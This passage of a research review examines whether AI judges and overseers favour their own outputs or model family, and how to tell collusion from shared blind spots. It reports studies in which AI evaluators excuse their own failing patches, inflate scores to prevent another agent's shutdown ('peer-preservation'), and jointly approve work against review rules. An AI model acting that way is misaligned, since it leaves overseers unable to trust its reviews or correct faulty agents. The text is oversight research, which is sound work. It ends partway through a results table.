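Goulas and colleagues tried to explain the harsh-mark effect by asking teachers what they thought of the grader. In their mediation analysis, the grader's perceived ability accounted for 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility for 47%. These shares add up to 120% because they come from separate analyses of overlapping opinions, so they can't be treated as separate parts of the effect. Teachers also gave these opinions after marking the work, when a teacher who had just left a 5 unchanged had a reason to call the grader competent.

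The result for ability is also hard to reconcile with the explanation. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague, even when the mark was harsh. If teachers leave a mark alone because they think the grader is able, their lower opinion of the AI should have led them to correct more and reduced the error. In the analysis, ability instead increased the error. The researchers call this evidence suggestive and propose experiments that vary what teachers know about the grader, such as its record of accuracy.

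### Ten AI judges and their own selections

When an AI judge prefers its own writing, it may be responding to the quality of the text, its familiar style or the knowledge of who wrote it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, removed style from the comparison by giving the judges no model-written text. They had ten models choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences about events, characters, settings and style. Each model did this 30 times, for a total of 300 selections.

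The same models then scored every selection three times without knowing its source. They rated each one from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, how well the ingredients depended on one another, and whether the story would be worth telling. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than the rest. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 4.88 to 3.79, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best.

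After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, they found that judges gave their own work an average advantage of 0.18 points. This fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that had given nearly every selection similar scores. When they included all ten judges and allowed the size of the bias to differ between them, the estimate was again 0.18, with an interval of −0.08 to 0.44. The blind experiment therefore gives no good evidence of a general bias, but individual judges may still favour or penalise their own work.

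For the label experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections of similar quality. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model, which the judge had scored within 0.25 points of each other overall, and within one point on each of the four criteria, when it didn't know the source. There were 40 pairs per judge. The judge then scored each selection separately, sometimes with a prompt calling it "your own selection" and sometimes with one crediting "another language model". No prompt named a model, so the reputation of a particular company could not affect the result. The average scores were:

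| Who made the selection | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The researchers separated the effects of the label and the true source with the model

score = β₀ + β_L × label + β_A × source + β_LA × (label × source) + judge + selection,

where the label and the source are each 1 for the judge itself and 0 for another model, and the last two terms allow for severe judges and good selections. The label's effect, β_L, was 0.43 points. The effect of the true source was 0.02, and the interaction was −0.01, which means that the label worked equally well whether it was true or false. The tiny source effect is not a separate discovery, because the researchers had chosen the pairs to have similar scores. It shows that the matching worked.

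All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own work than to selections credited to another model. Compared with their blind scores, six judges both raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered scores for work credited to another model. Claude Opus 4.7 added 0.28 points to work labeled as its own and scored the rest about the same as it had blind. GPT-5.5 took 0.34 points off work credited to another model but didn't raise its scores for work labeled as its own.

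Labels also changed the judges' scores for research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1. The experiments don't establish whether judges react the same way to clues they notice themselves, or on tasks with a checkable right answer.

### Recognising an author without a name

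The unlabelled selections still contained clues about which model had made them. Chae and colleagues compared each selection with the other 299 and guessed its source from the five most similar. This classifier was right 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. It identified all 30 selections by GPT-5.5 but only three of the 30 by Mistral Large 3. It had the advantage of labelled examples from every model, and the researchers suggest that the signal may have been too weak for a judge to notice.

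Ordinary prose contains much stronger clues to its source. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked AI models to name the source of a single text, without examples, a list of candidates or web access. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of texts by models from eight other developers. It almost never identified the exact version of a model released in 2026. Removing the model's name from a memo may therefore hide which version wrote it but not which company developed the model.

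AI models can also recognise human writers from their text. Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 55% of about 15,000 confidential peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Having another AI paraphrase the text does not reliably prevent this. In a smaller set of private reviews, it cut two other models' success rate from about 41% to 15%, but it made little difference for research papers. Desai and colleagues had asked the models to identify the author, and an overseer that could do so if asked might not do so while reviewing, or might not let it affect the verdict.

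### Testing whether the blind held

The usual test of blinding is to ask overseers who they think produced the work. According to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, most trials never measure whether blinding succeeded. One that did is He, Kwan and colleagues' 2023 trial of human overseers, *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*. Cardiologists reviewed 3,495 heart ultrasounds, each with an initial estimate of how much blood the heart pumps out per beat. An AI had made about half of the estimates, and trained technicians had made the rest. After each review, the cardiologist guessed the source or said they were unsure.

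A common measure, the Bang blinding index, is calculated separately for each source:

index = share of correct guesses − share of incorrect guesses.

An index of 0 means guesses were no better than chance, and 1 means every guess was correct. For the AI's estimates, cardiologists guessed right 557 times, guessed wrong 427 times and were unsure 756 times, so the index was (557 − 427) / 1,740 = 0.07. For the technicians' estimates it was 0.09. Researchers usually count anything between −0.2 and 0.2 as good blinding. However, *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) calculates intervals for both figures that exclude zero, so the blinding was not perfect.

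An index for one source can mislead if overseers always make the same guess. In an acupuncture trial cited by Muñoz Laguna and colleagues, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, but 19 of the 21 who had the sham treatment also thought it was real. The first result alone would wrongly suggest that blinding had failed completely. Results from AI judges can mislead in the same way. In the ten-model test in *Know Thyself?* (2025), a judge could score 90% by always denying that it had written the text. To avoid this error, researchers can compare how often overseers guess "AI" for work done by an AI and for work done by a person. In the ultrasound trial these rates were 57% and 42%, excluding unsure answers.

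An experimenter can use a separate run to ask an AI overseer who wrote the work, so that the question doesn't draw its attention to authorship before the verdict. But the overseer's answer may reflect its opinion of the work's quality instead of any recognition of the author. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which models asked to pick out their own text picked what they thought was the best answer. A wrong guess doesn't prove that the blinding worked either. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that a model's next-word predictions are less uncertain after text it wrote itself than after other models' text, so a model may react to its own work without being able to identify it.

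A more direct test is to alter the clues to authorship and see whether the verdict changes. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer reading-comprehension questions and then judge their own answers against those of other models. They focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made judges less likely to recognise it and less likely to prefer it. The edits might have made the answers worse, so the researchers also showed the edited pairs to judges that had written neither answer. Those judges' preferences changed much less, which suggests that the clues to authorship had influenced the original verdicts.

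### Influence through content

Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the remaining differences in style by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, but judges recognised their own answers more often and favoured their own wrong answers more. With the two answers nearly the same in style, the judges apparently chose the one they agreed with. Blinding can't remove that clue, because an overseer has to know what an answer says to judge it.

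Blinding can remove influence that comes from an author's reputation, but not influence that comes from the work itself. If a coding agent falsely claims that the user has agreed to an upload, hiding the agent's name does not make the claim less convincing.

The cardiologists were probably influenced in this way even though they rarely knew the source of an estimate. Their final figures differed from the initial estimate by an average of 2.8 percentage points when it came from the AI and 3.8 when it came from a technician. The final figures differed more from another cardiologist's earlier reading of the same scan, by 6.3 points in the AI group and 7.2 in the technician group. He and colleagues attribute the closer match with the initial estimate to anchoring, the tendency to stay near the first number one sees. The match may also be partly due to good initial estimates that needed little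 correction.

The cardiologists made substantial changes to 16.8% of the AI's estimates and 27.2% of the technicians'. Blinding makes it unlikely that this difference came from the AI's reputation, but cardiologists may leave an estimate largely unchanged because it is accurate or because it looks convincing. The final figures were about a point closer to the earlier readings when the review had started from the AI's estimate than when it had started from a technician's, which suggests that the AI's estimates were more accurate.

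## Do AI overseers go easier on models like themselves?

In most experiments, AI overseers go easier on models like themselves, though the effect varies a lot between models and is sometimes absent. They tend to support work by their own model family more than other overseers support the same work, which is called same-family leniency. Models can also show self-attribution bias, rating an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own. Both effects are easy to overstate, because work by the judge's own family may deserve the higher rating.

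### Bias or better work?

When a Qwen model compares answers from several model families and usually picks Qwen's, it may be lenient towards its own family, or Qwen's answers may be better. Conversely, a judge that picks its own family's answers only half the time looks fair, but it is biased if those answers should win less often.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated the two explanations by having models from four families judge one another's answers. Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 models each answered 194 prompts, which gave six pairs of answers per prompt. A judge from each family compared every pair twice, once in each order, for a total of 9,312 judgements. Each judge was a different model from the one that answered for its family, so no judge saw its own answers. An answer scored 1 if it won in both orders, 0 if it lost in both, and 0.5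 if the winner changed with the order.

Let P(j,c) be the average score that judge j gave to answers from family c. It can be split into four parts:

P(j,c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc,

where μ is the overall average, a_j is the judge's general generosity, b_c is how good the panel as a whole finds family c's answers, and γ_jc is any extra support that this particular judge gives this particular family. The b terms sum to zero, and so do the γ terms for each judge and for each family. Every comparison hands out exactly one point, so no judge can be more generous overall than another. That makes μ = 0.5 and a_j = 0. For a family f, same-family leniency is γ_ff.

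The obvious way to measure it is to take one judge and compare its support for its own family with its support for the other three. In a table with a row for each judge and a column for each family of answers, this compares cells along a row. The judge's score for its own family is 0.5 + b_f + γ_ff. Because the b and γ terms sum to zero, its average for the other three is 0.5 − (b_f + γ_ff)/3. The difference is

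row score = 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff),

which includes b_f, the quality of the family's answers. A strong family therefore makes its judge look biased, and a weak one hides its judge's bias.

Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers the same and changed the judge, which compares cells down a column. The other three judges give family f an average of 0.5 + b_f − γ_ff/3. Now b_f appears on both sides and cancels:

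column score = 4/3 × γ_ff.

The two methods give very different pictures of the four families (small discrepancies are due to rounding):

| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Row score | Column score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
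| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

The Qwen and Yi judges were equally lenient, with both scoring 0.076 when the answers are held fixed. Their row scores, 0.160 for Qwen and −0.004 for Yi, make the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair. Qwen's score falls when the answers are held fixed because the other judges liked Qwen's answers too. Yi's score rises because the other judges gave its relative's answers much less support than they gave the rest, while Yi's judge gave them only slightly less.

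Leniency averaged 6.7 percentage points across the four families (interval 5.3 to 8.4). The row scores have the same average because the b terms cancel across the whole panel. The row method misleads only when used to identify which families are biased.

A column score can't show whether the Qwen judge was too generous to Qwen's answers or the other three judges were too harsh. The size of the effect also depends heavily on which judges are on the panel. Removing the Qwen judge cuts it to 3.7 points, while removing any other judge leaves it between 7.1 and 9.1.

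These judges, whose models date from 2024, were also unreliable in a way unrelated to model family. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Random error can't explain a rate above 50%, because if a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. The Gemma judge must often have followed the order of the answers. Judging each pair in both orders keeps the order effect from looking like family preference, but it also hides any real family preference in the pairs that flipped.

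### Human ratings and familiar text

Awuni and colleagues also had people compare 400 of the pairs without knowing who wrote the answers. Two annotators agreed on 266 pairs, and 248 of these could be matched to verdicts from all four judges. In a regression on those 248 pairs, the coefficient for sharing a family with the judge was 0.370, which multiplies the odds of support by about 1.45. Adding the human verdicts to the regression raised the coefficient slightly, to 0.382. One might expect it to shrink if the related answers had simply been better.

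But this check was almost bound to come out this way, because all four judges saw every pair and exactly one of them was related to any given answer. The human verdict on that answer is the same for the related judge and the unrelated ones, so it can't explain a difference between them. The slight rise is typical of this kind of regression when an analyst adds a variable that helps predict the outcome. A more informative test would take the pairs on which the related judge disagreed with the other three and count how often people sided with the related judge. If they usually did, its verdicts would reflect real merits that the others missed.

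Familiarity may account for part of the leniency. A language model can compute the probability of each token in a text it didn't write. The judges gave tokens a typical probability of about 50% in answers from their own model family, compared with about 25% in answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to a regression, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

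They treat the 61% as an association, not as the share of leniency that familiarity causes. Models in a family probably learned from similar data, which could make their text predictable to one another and give them the same standards for judging answers. To separate these two effects, an experimenter would have to make answers more or less predictable without changing their quality.

### Do newer models still do this?

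Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, applied the column method to eight much newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. The models answered 620 clinical questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges ranked it. All eight favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol).

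How often a judge preferred its own answer was again a poor measure of its bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges usually ranked that answer first too, and the model's bias was 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of the competing ones, but still ranked it higher than the other judges did.

The judges also scored each answer out of 5. The column method can mislead when applied to these scores, because some judges give lower marks to everything, so a_j is no longer zero. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. It apparently marked all answers harshly, and other models' answers more harshly than its own. An analyst who uses scores therefore has to correct for each judge's average as well as each answer's.

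Judges ranked answers by their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This average mixes a judge's treatment of its own answer with its treatment of the other answer from its family, and Ansari and colleagues say that their family analysis can't separate the two. Combining it with the 1.22 gives a rough separation. Let s be the advantage a judge gives its own answer and f the advantage it gives the other model in its family, both relative to the six judges from other families. Then

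(s + f)/2 = 1.27 and s − f/7 = 1.22,

because one of the seven other judges in the 1.22 comparison is itself a relative. Solving these gives s ≈ 1.39 and f ≈ 1.16. If both averages weight the answers equally, the judges favoured a relative's answer nearly as much as their own. Someone who replaced an overseer with another model from the same family would remove very little of the bias.

Each model answered each question only once, and doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so some judges may have been right to rank their own answers higher. Not every judge shows the effect. In a similar comparison in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters preferred feedback from Qwen models about 2.8 points less than other judges did.

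### Is self-preference a measurement artefact?

A model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution. If it has to choose between its own wrong answer and a correct one, it may guess, and will then pick its own about half the time. Many earlier studies counted all of those choices as self-preference.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the effect comes from such guesses. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than the competing answer and measured how much support the judge gave its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the competing one, and counted only the drop in support as self-preference. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62% and other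 models' wrong answers about 43%, so its self-preference was 19 points. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 35.5% and other models' wrong answers almost the same, so its self-preference was 0.3 points. Across 37,448 comparisons, the correction removed 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method had measured.

That figure is high partly because the older method counts every vote for the judge's own inferior answer, so a judge that flipped a coin would score 50%. Results also vary widely around the average. On MMLU, self-preference rose steadily with size among five Qwen models, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 supported their own inferior summaries about 18 to 23 points less than other models' inferior ones.

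Guessing can distort the column method's results too. If Qwen models get a question wrong and the other three families get it right, a Qwen judge that can't see the mistake might support Qwen's answer half the time, while the other judges never do. The column comparison would then show 50 points of leniency, even if the Qwen judge would have guessed the same way about any model's wrong answer. In that case, Roytburg and colleagues' substitution would correctly show no leniency.

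Substitution has a different weakness, because its matching rule allows replacement answers from the judge's own model family. If a Qwen judge favours all Qwen models, replacing its own wrong answer with another Qwen model's would leave its support almost unchanged, and real family leniency would look like guessing. The calculation from Ansari and colleagues' rankings suggests that this effect could be large. The finding that most self-preference disappears is therefore compatible with the finding that family leniency survives, since the first concerns a judge's extra preference for exactly its own answer and the second concerns its preference for a whole family.

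A better experiment would combine the two methods. Judges from several model families, all equally good at the task, would grade wrong answers that contain the same mistake but were written by the judge itself, a related model or an unrelated model. Published studies have come close to parts of this design.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used requirements that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a given test. For requirements that an answer had failed, they measured how often each judge wrongly marked them as met. On programming problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code by unrelated models. The ratio is large partly because GPT-5 seldom made the mistake with unrelated models' code. Overall, 97% of its verdicts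 were correct.

This comparison doesn't adjust for difficulty, and a good programmer's bugs may be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the answers by how often the 12 judges had assessed them correctly. In the three hardest groups, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15. The ratio for OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-120b fell from about 6 overall to about 1 in the hardest group. But this control can't rule out that GPT-5 misread a problem in the same way when writing the code and when judging it. On the instruction-following tasks, only two of the 12 judges were clearly more lenient towards themselves. On medical conversations, both Llama judges were harsher on their own answers.

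When no program can check the answers, researchers often use other AI models to decide which are equally good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) paired answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale, and found that more capable models were often no less biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also uses three outside models to set its standard of quality. These standards are only as neutral as the models that set them, and a GPT or Gemini judge may favor answers from its own model family.

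The material being judged also matters. Chae and colleagues' blind test of story ingredients gave no good evidence of general self-preference. The ingredients contained no familiar wording for a judge to prefer, so the result fits the link between leniency and predictable text, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a modest bias.

### Judging an action in one's own turn

A conversation with a language model alternates between the user's turns and the model's. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, used this to change an action's apparent author without changing the action. They studied ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three formats:

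- In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation, and the model rated it.
- In the previous-turn format, the action appeared in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response.

The same model rates the same action in both the baseline and previous-turn conditions, so neither the model's strictness nor the quality of the work can explain a difference between the ratings.

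The clearest results come from software patches, since running the project's tests shows which ones work. The measure is again AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier turn of the model's own, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in one response. AUROC fell because being in the model's own turn raised the ratings of failing patches the most.

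GPT-5 could tell its failing patches from its working ones almost perfectly when it saw them in a new conversation, so guessing doesn't explain why it later excused its mistakes.

The format was also not enough to cause the effect. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the patches appeared in Claude's own turns. The bias was generally largest when models rated work they had just produced, and it often disappeared when they rated someone else's work. A developer who tests an overseer on a fixed set of examples could therefore miss the problem completely. However, models also rated some pre-written computer actions as less risky when these appeared in their own turns.

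The effect on a single decision can be extreme. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when they had written it themselves, after someone had planted harmful instructions in the project's files. In a simulation involving confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 when the leak appeared in a new conversation, but 0 when it appeared in the model's own turn. Large changes in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times less common. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently help.

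Khullar and colleagues don't establish why this happens. A model may recognise its own work, or producing an action may make it more likely to defend that action. The result doesn't require copies of a model to cooperate deliberately, although it can look that way. Developers can avoid the format by sending the action to a new conversation for review, but this takes more computing power because the model has to read the material again. A new conversation doesn't remove same-family leniency, because the reviewer is still the same model.

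### Why explicit labels matter in one study and hardly at all in another

Khullar and colleagues also varied whether the prompt in the baseline format attributed an insecure patch to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. Each model's average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across these versions, and the researchers concluded that explicit wording did not reliably produce the bias. By contrast, Chae and colleagues found that labels alone changed scores by 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

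The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of Chae and colleagues' scale, and half a point is 5% of Khullar and colleagues'. For research proposals, Chae and colleagues found a label effect of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, which is well under Khullar and colleagues' half point. Chae and colleagues collected thousands of repeated ratings to detect small shifts, while Khullar and colleagues compared labels with the much larger effect of a model's own turn. The tasks may also matter, because a judge can identify the fault in an insecure patch whoever wrote it, while a choice of story ingredients has no right answer.

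Ansari and colleagues also tested labels by showing judges the names of the models. Self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places, so the names did not make judges favour their own answers more than the rest of the panel did. But because every judge saw the names, this comparison would not detect a famous name improving an answer's rank equally with all of them.

Models from the same company can also differ in how much they favour models like themselves. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which Claude models rated transcripts after being told that Claude had written them. The label changed the ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, but the older Haiku 4.5 clearly favoured the transcripts labelled as Claude's, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

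## How can collusion be told apart from shared blind spots?

An AI overseer that approves another model's faulty work has colluded only if it recognised the fault. To test for this, experimenters can first check that the overseer catches the fault when it has no reason to overlook it. They can then keep the fault the same and change the overseer's situation, for example by telling it that a low score will get the other model shut down.

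Suppose a coding agent submits a software change that sometimes deletes customer records, and the overseer approves it. There are four possible explanations, and more than one can be true at once:

- The overseer could not see the fault, because it lacked the skill or the evidence.
- The overseer makes the same error as the agent, perhaps because both models learned from similar data.
- The overseer is lenient by habit and passes doubtful work from anyone.
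- The overseer saw the fault and let it pass, which is collusion if this benefits the agent or both of them.

In their simplest forms, these explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes one thing:

| Explanation | Low scores now harm the agent | Another model replaces the agent | Overseer loses its memory | Reward for approving stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not see the fault | No change | No change | No change | No change |
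| Makes the same error | No change | Catches more, if the new model's errors differ | No change | No change |
| Lenient by habit | No change | No change | No change, unless it learned the habit on the job | No change at first |
| Saw it and let it pass | Approves more | Approves less, at least for a while | Approves less, if past dealings matter | Approves less, if it wanted the reward |

Leniency toward models from its own family could also make an overseer stricter when an unrelated model takes over. If the new model submits exactly the same faulty work, a shared blind spot would cause no such change, because the overseer would miss the error whichever model submitted it.

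### Planted faults

Researchers test whether an overseer can see a fault by planting one in work that is otherwise correct. They also need to show the overseer the correct version, because an overseer that flags everything will catch every planted fault.

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took 193 correct sequences of actions in a patient-records system and made 416 copies with one error each, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory check. Six AI judges reviewed the originals and the copies separately, and Ghafouri measured how much more often they flagged the copies than the originals.

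Many of the errors did not affect the agent's final answer. Judges that saw only this answer flagged 56% of the correct originals, and they flagged copies with these hidden errors no more often (a difference of −0.01). Anyone who looked only at the faulty copies would have thought the judges were catching about half the errors. When the judges also saw the agent's actions and the system's replies, the difference rose to 0.81, and they flagged only 7% of the originals. An overseer that sees only the final answer can't be colluding when it fails to flag a skipped check that the answer doesn't reveal.

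AI judges can miss most errors without favouring models from their own family. In *EngTrace* (2025), which tests engineering reasoning, removing the judge from a model's own family changed that model's score by at most 0.006. Yet for all but one of the models they evaluated, each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps.

A planted fault also has to be about as hard to spot as the one in dispute. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes an AI auditor that searched for planted faults in 24 medical prediction models, three times each. It found the fault in 69 of 72 runs, and all three misses involved the same model, whose fault was the smallest of its type. The auditor's success with larger faults would not show that it could have spotted the smallest one.

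Suppose the overseer of the coding agent flags the record-deleting fault in 90% of neutral runs, but in only 50% when a rejection would get the agent shut down. Neither an inability to detect the fault nor an error shared with the agent can explain the drop. But the overseer may have missed the fault in the runs it approved, because the added pressure could have made it read less carefully. Evidence that it recognised the fault has to come from those runs, such as notes in which it describes the fault before approving the change.

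### Errors that models share

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure agreement beyond what accuracy would produce. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

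Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, calculated from the probability each gives to every option. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if their accuracies stayed the same but their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options.

For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on another 1% (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 4), so chance agreement is 65%. If they actually agree on 79%, κ = (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.4.

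Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark answers by 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). This can happen without favouritism, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer will mark it as right. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues note that these are correlations, and that proving causation would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

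CAPA doesn't adjust for the difficulty of each question. Models with nothing in common may fail together on hard questions or choose the same tempting wrong answer. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares joint failures with the number expected at each level of difficulty. If two models each fail 10% of questions at some level, chance alone would make both fail on 1%. The paper's first index gives extra weight to joint failures on easy questions, because difficulty is less likely to explain them. A second index tests whether two models choose the same wrong option more often than its general popularity predicts. Among 18 models, both indices correlated at about 0.5 with judges' tendency to approve too many of another model's answers.

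Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, make a similar correction for tempting answers. They found that models whose writing was similar in sequential structure, measured by how well a program could compress their texts together, also shared more errors on unrelated tests. Shared errors exceeded chance by an average of 0.167 for the most similar pairs of models and 0.086 for the least similar. An overseer that differs from an agent in this way might therefore share fewer of its blind spots, but probably still some.

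Using another company's model is no guarantee of independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent errors would produce. With an average error correlation of 0.56, the three judges supply about as much evidence as

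3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

independent judges. Adjusting for how difficult weaker models found each question hardly changed the correlations between frontier judges on this benchmark. Some of the shared "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key, which accurate judges would all contradict. Even so, when three leading models approve the same faulty work, their agreement is poor evidence of a conspiracy.

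### When a low score has consequences

Errors from shared blind spots should not depend on what happens to the model under review. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested this by having three AI judges rate the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe after different messages about the consequences. One said that low scores would lead to retraining, another that they would lead to permanent removal, and a third that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

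The largest change in the main results came from the deployment message, which lowered one judge's rate of "unsafe" verdicts on borderline harmful responses from 33.1% to 23.3%. The average effect was much smaller. The paper reports 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across two safety benchmarks, depending on the judge and the message, but averaging its detailed results gives smaller shifts, all under 3 points and some under 1. The experiment also had no placebo message, so telling the judge that the evaluation was important but had no consequences for the model might have had the same effect.

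Gupta and colleagues expected the deployment message to make judges stricter, but found that it made them more lenient. They suggest that this is because models have a trained habit of avoiding conflict. But a high score helps the model under review in all three versions, so the result fits favouritism equally well. A message saying that high scores lead to removal would distinguish these explanations, since judges with a lenient habit would still give high scores, while judges favouring the model would give low ones.

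Yujin Potter and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave AI evaluators a stronger reason to protect another model, and called the resulting behaviour peer-preservation. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication of their 2026 study, describes two scoring tasks. In one, the evaluator graded another agent's financial results from A to C. Steady losses called for a C, which would trigger the agent's shutdown. In the other, the evaluator scored 20 of the agent's outputs, which the researchers had designed to fall below the threshold for removal.

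The researchers varied the relationship between the two models through a record of past collaboration, which gave the other model a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The rates of score inflation were differences from a baseline, not raw shares of inflated scores.

The replication tested five models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and relationship. Across the scoring tasks and the study's other tests, evaluators favoured the other agent in all three relationships, and generally more so when the relationship was better. The size of the effect is less certain, because rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 points, and Potter's team also got different results when it tested Gemini again. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 points of the originals. Some Claude models openly refused tasks because they considered the shutdown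 unethical, which obstructs a review but doesn't deceive anyone.

A shared blind spot can't explain why an evaluator gives the same work a higher grade when it has a better relationship with the colleague who produced it. But the evaluator could reasonably treat a high trust score as evidence of competence and give doubtful work the benefit of the doubt, without considering the shutdown at all. To test this, experimenters could keep the trust score fixed and change only whether a low grade leads to shutdown.

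The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, evaluators protected humans and AI agents to a similar extent, with no significant difference. This counts against the idea that the evaluators were especially loyal to other AIs. According to Choi Hyun-jung in the South Korean newspaper *Dong-A Ilbo*, Potter's team says that "peer-preservation" names a pattern of behaviour under particular conditions and doesn't imply that models have feelings or motives of their own.

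### Collusion that outlasts its reward

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) changed the reward, the partner and the memory one at a time. Two copies of a model each checked a piece of code for bugs, then reviewed each other's result. The rules allowed a reviewer to approve only after reading its partner's complete log. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long and each message could hold only 200, so the rules always required a rejection. But the agents earned points for correctly judging whether their partner's work was right, so approving usually earned more points than rejecting.

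Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents approved anyway. This is a broad use of the word, because the approved work was often correct and the fault the agents overlooked was missing evidence. Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and resumed it several times with one change each time. There were 15 histories for each of three models. Both agents approved in this share of the later episodes:

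| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
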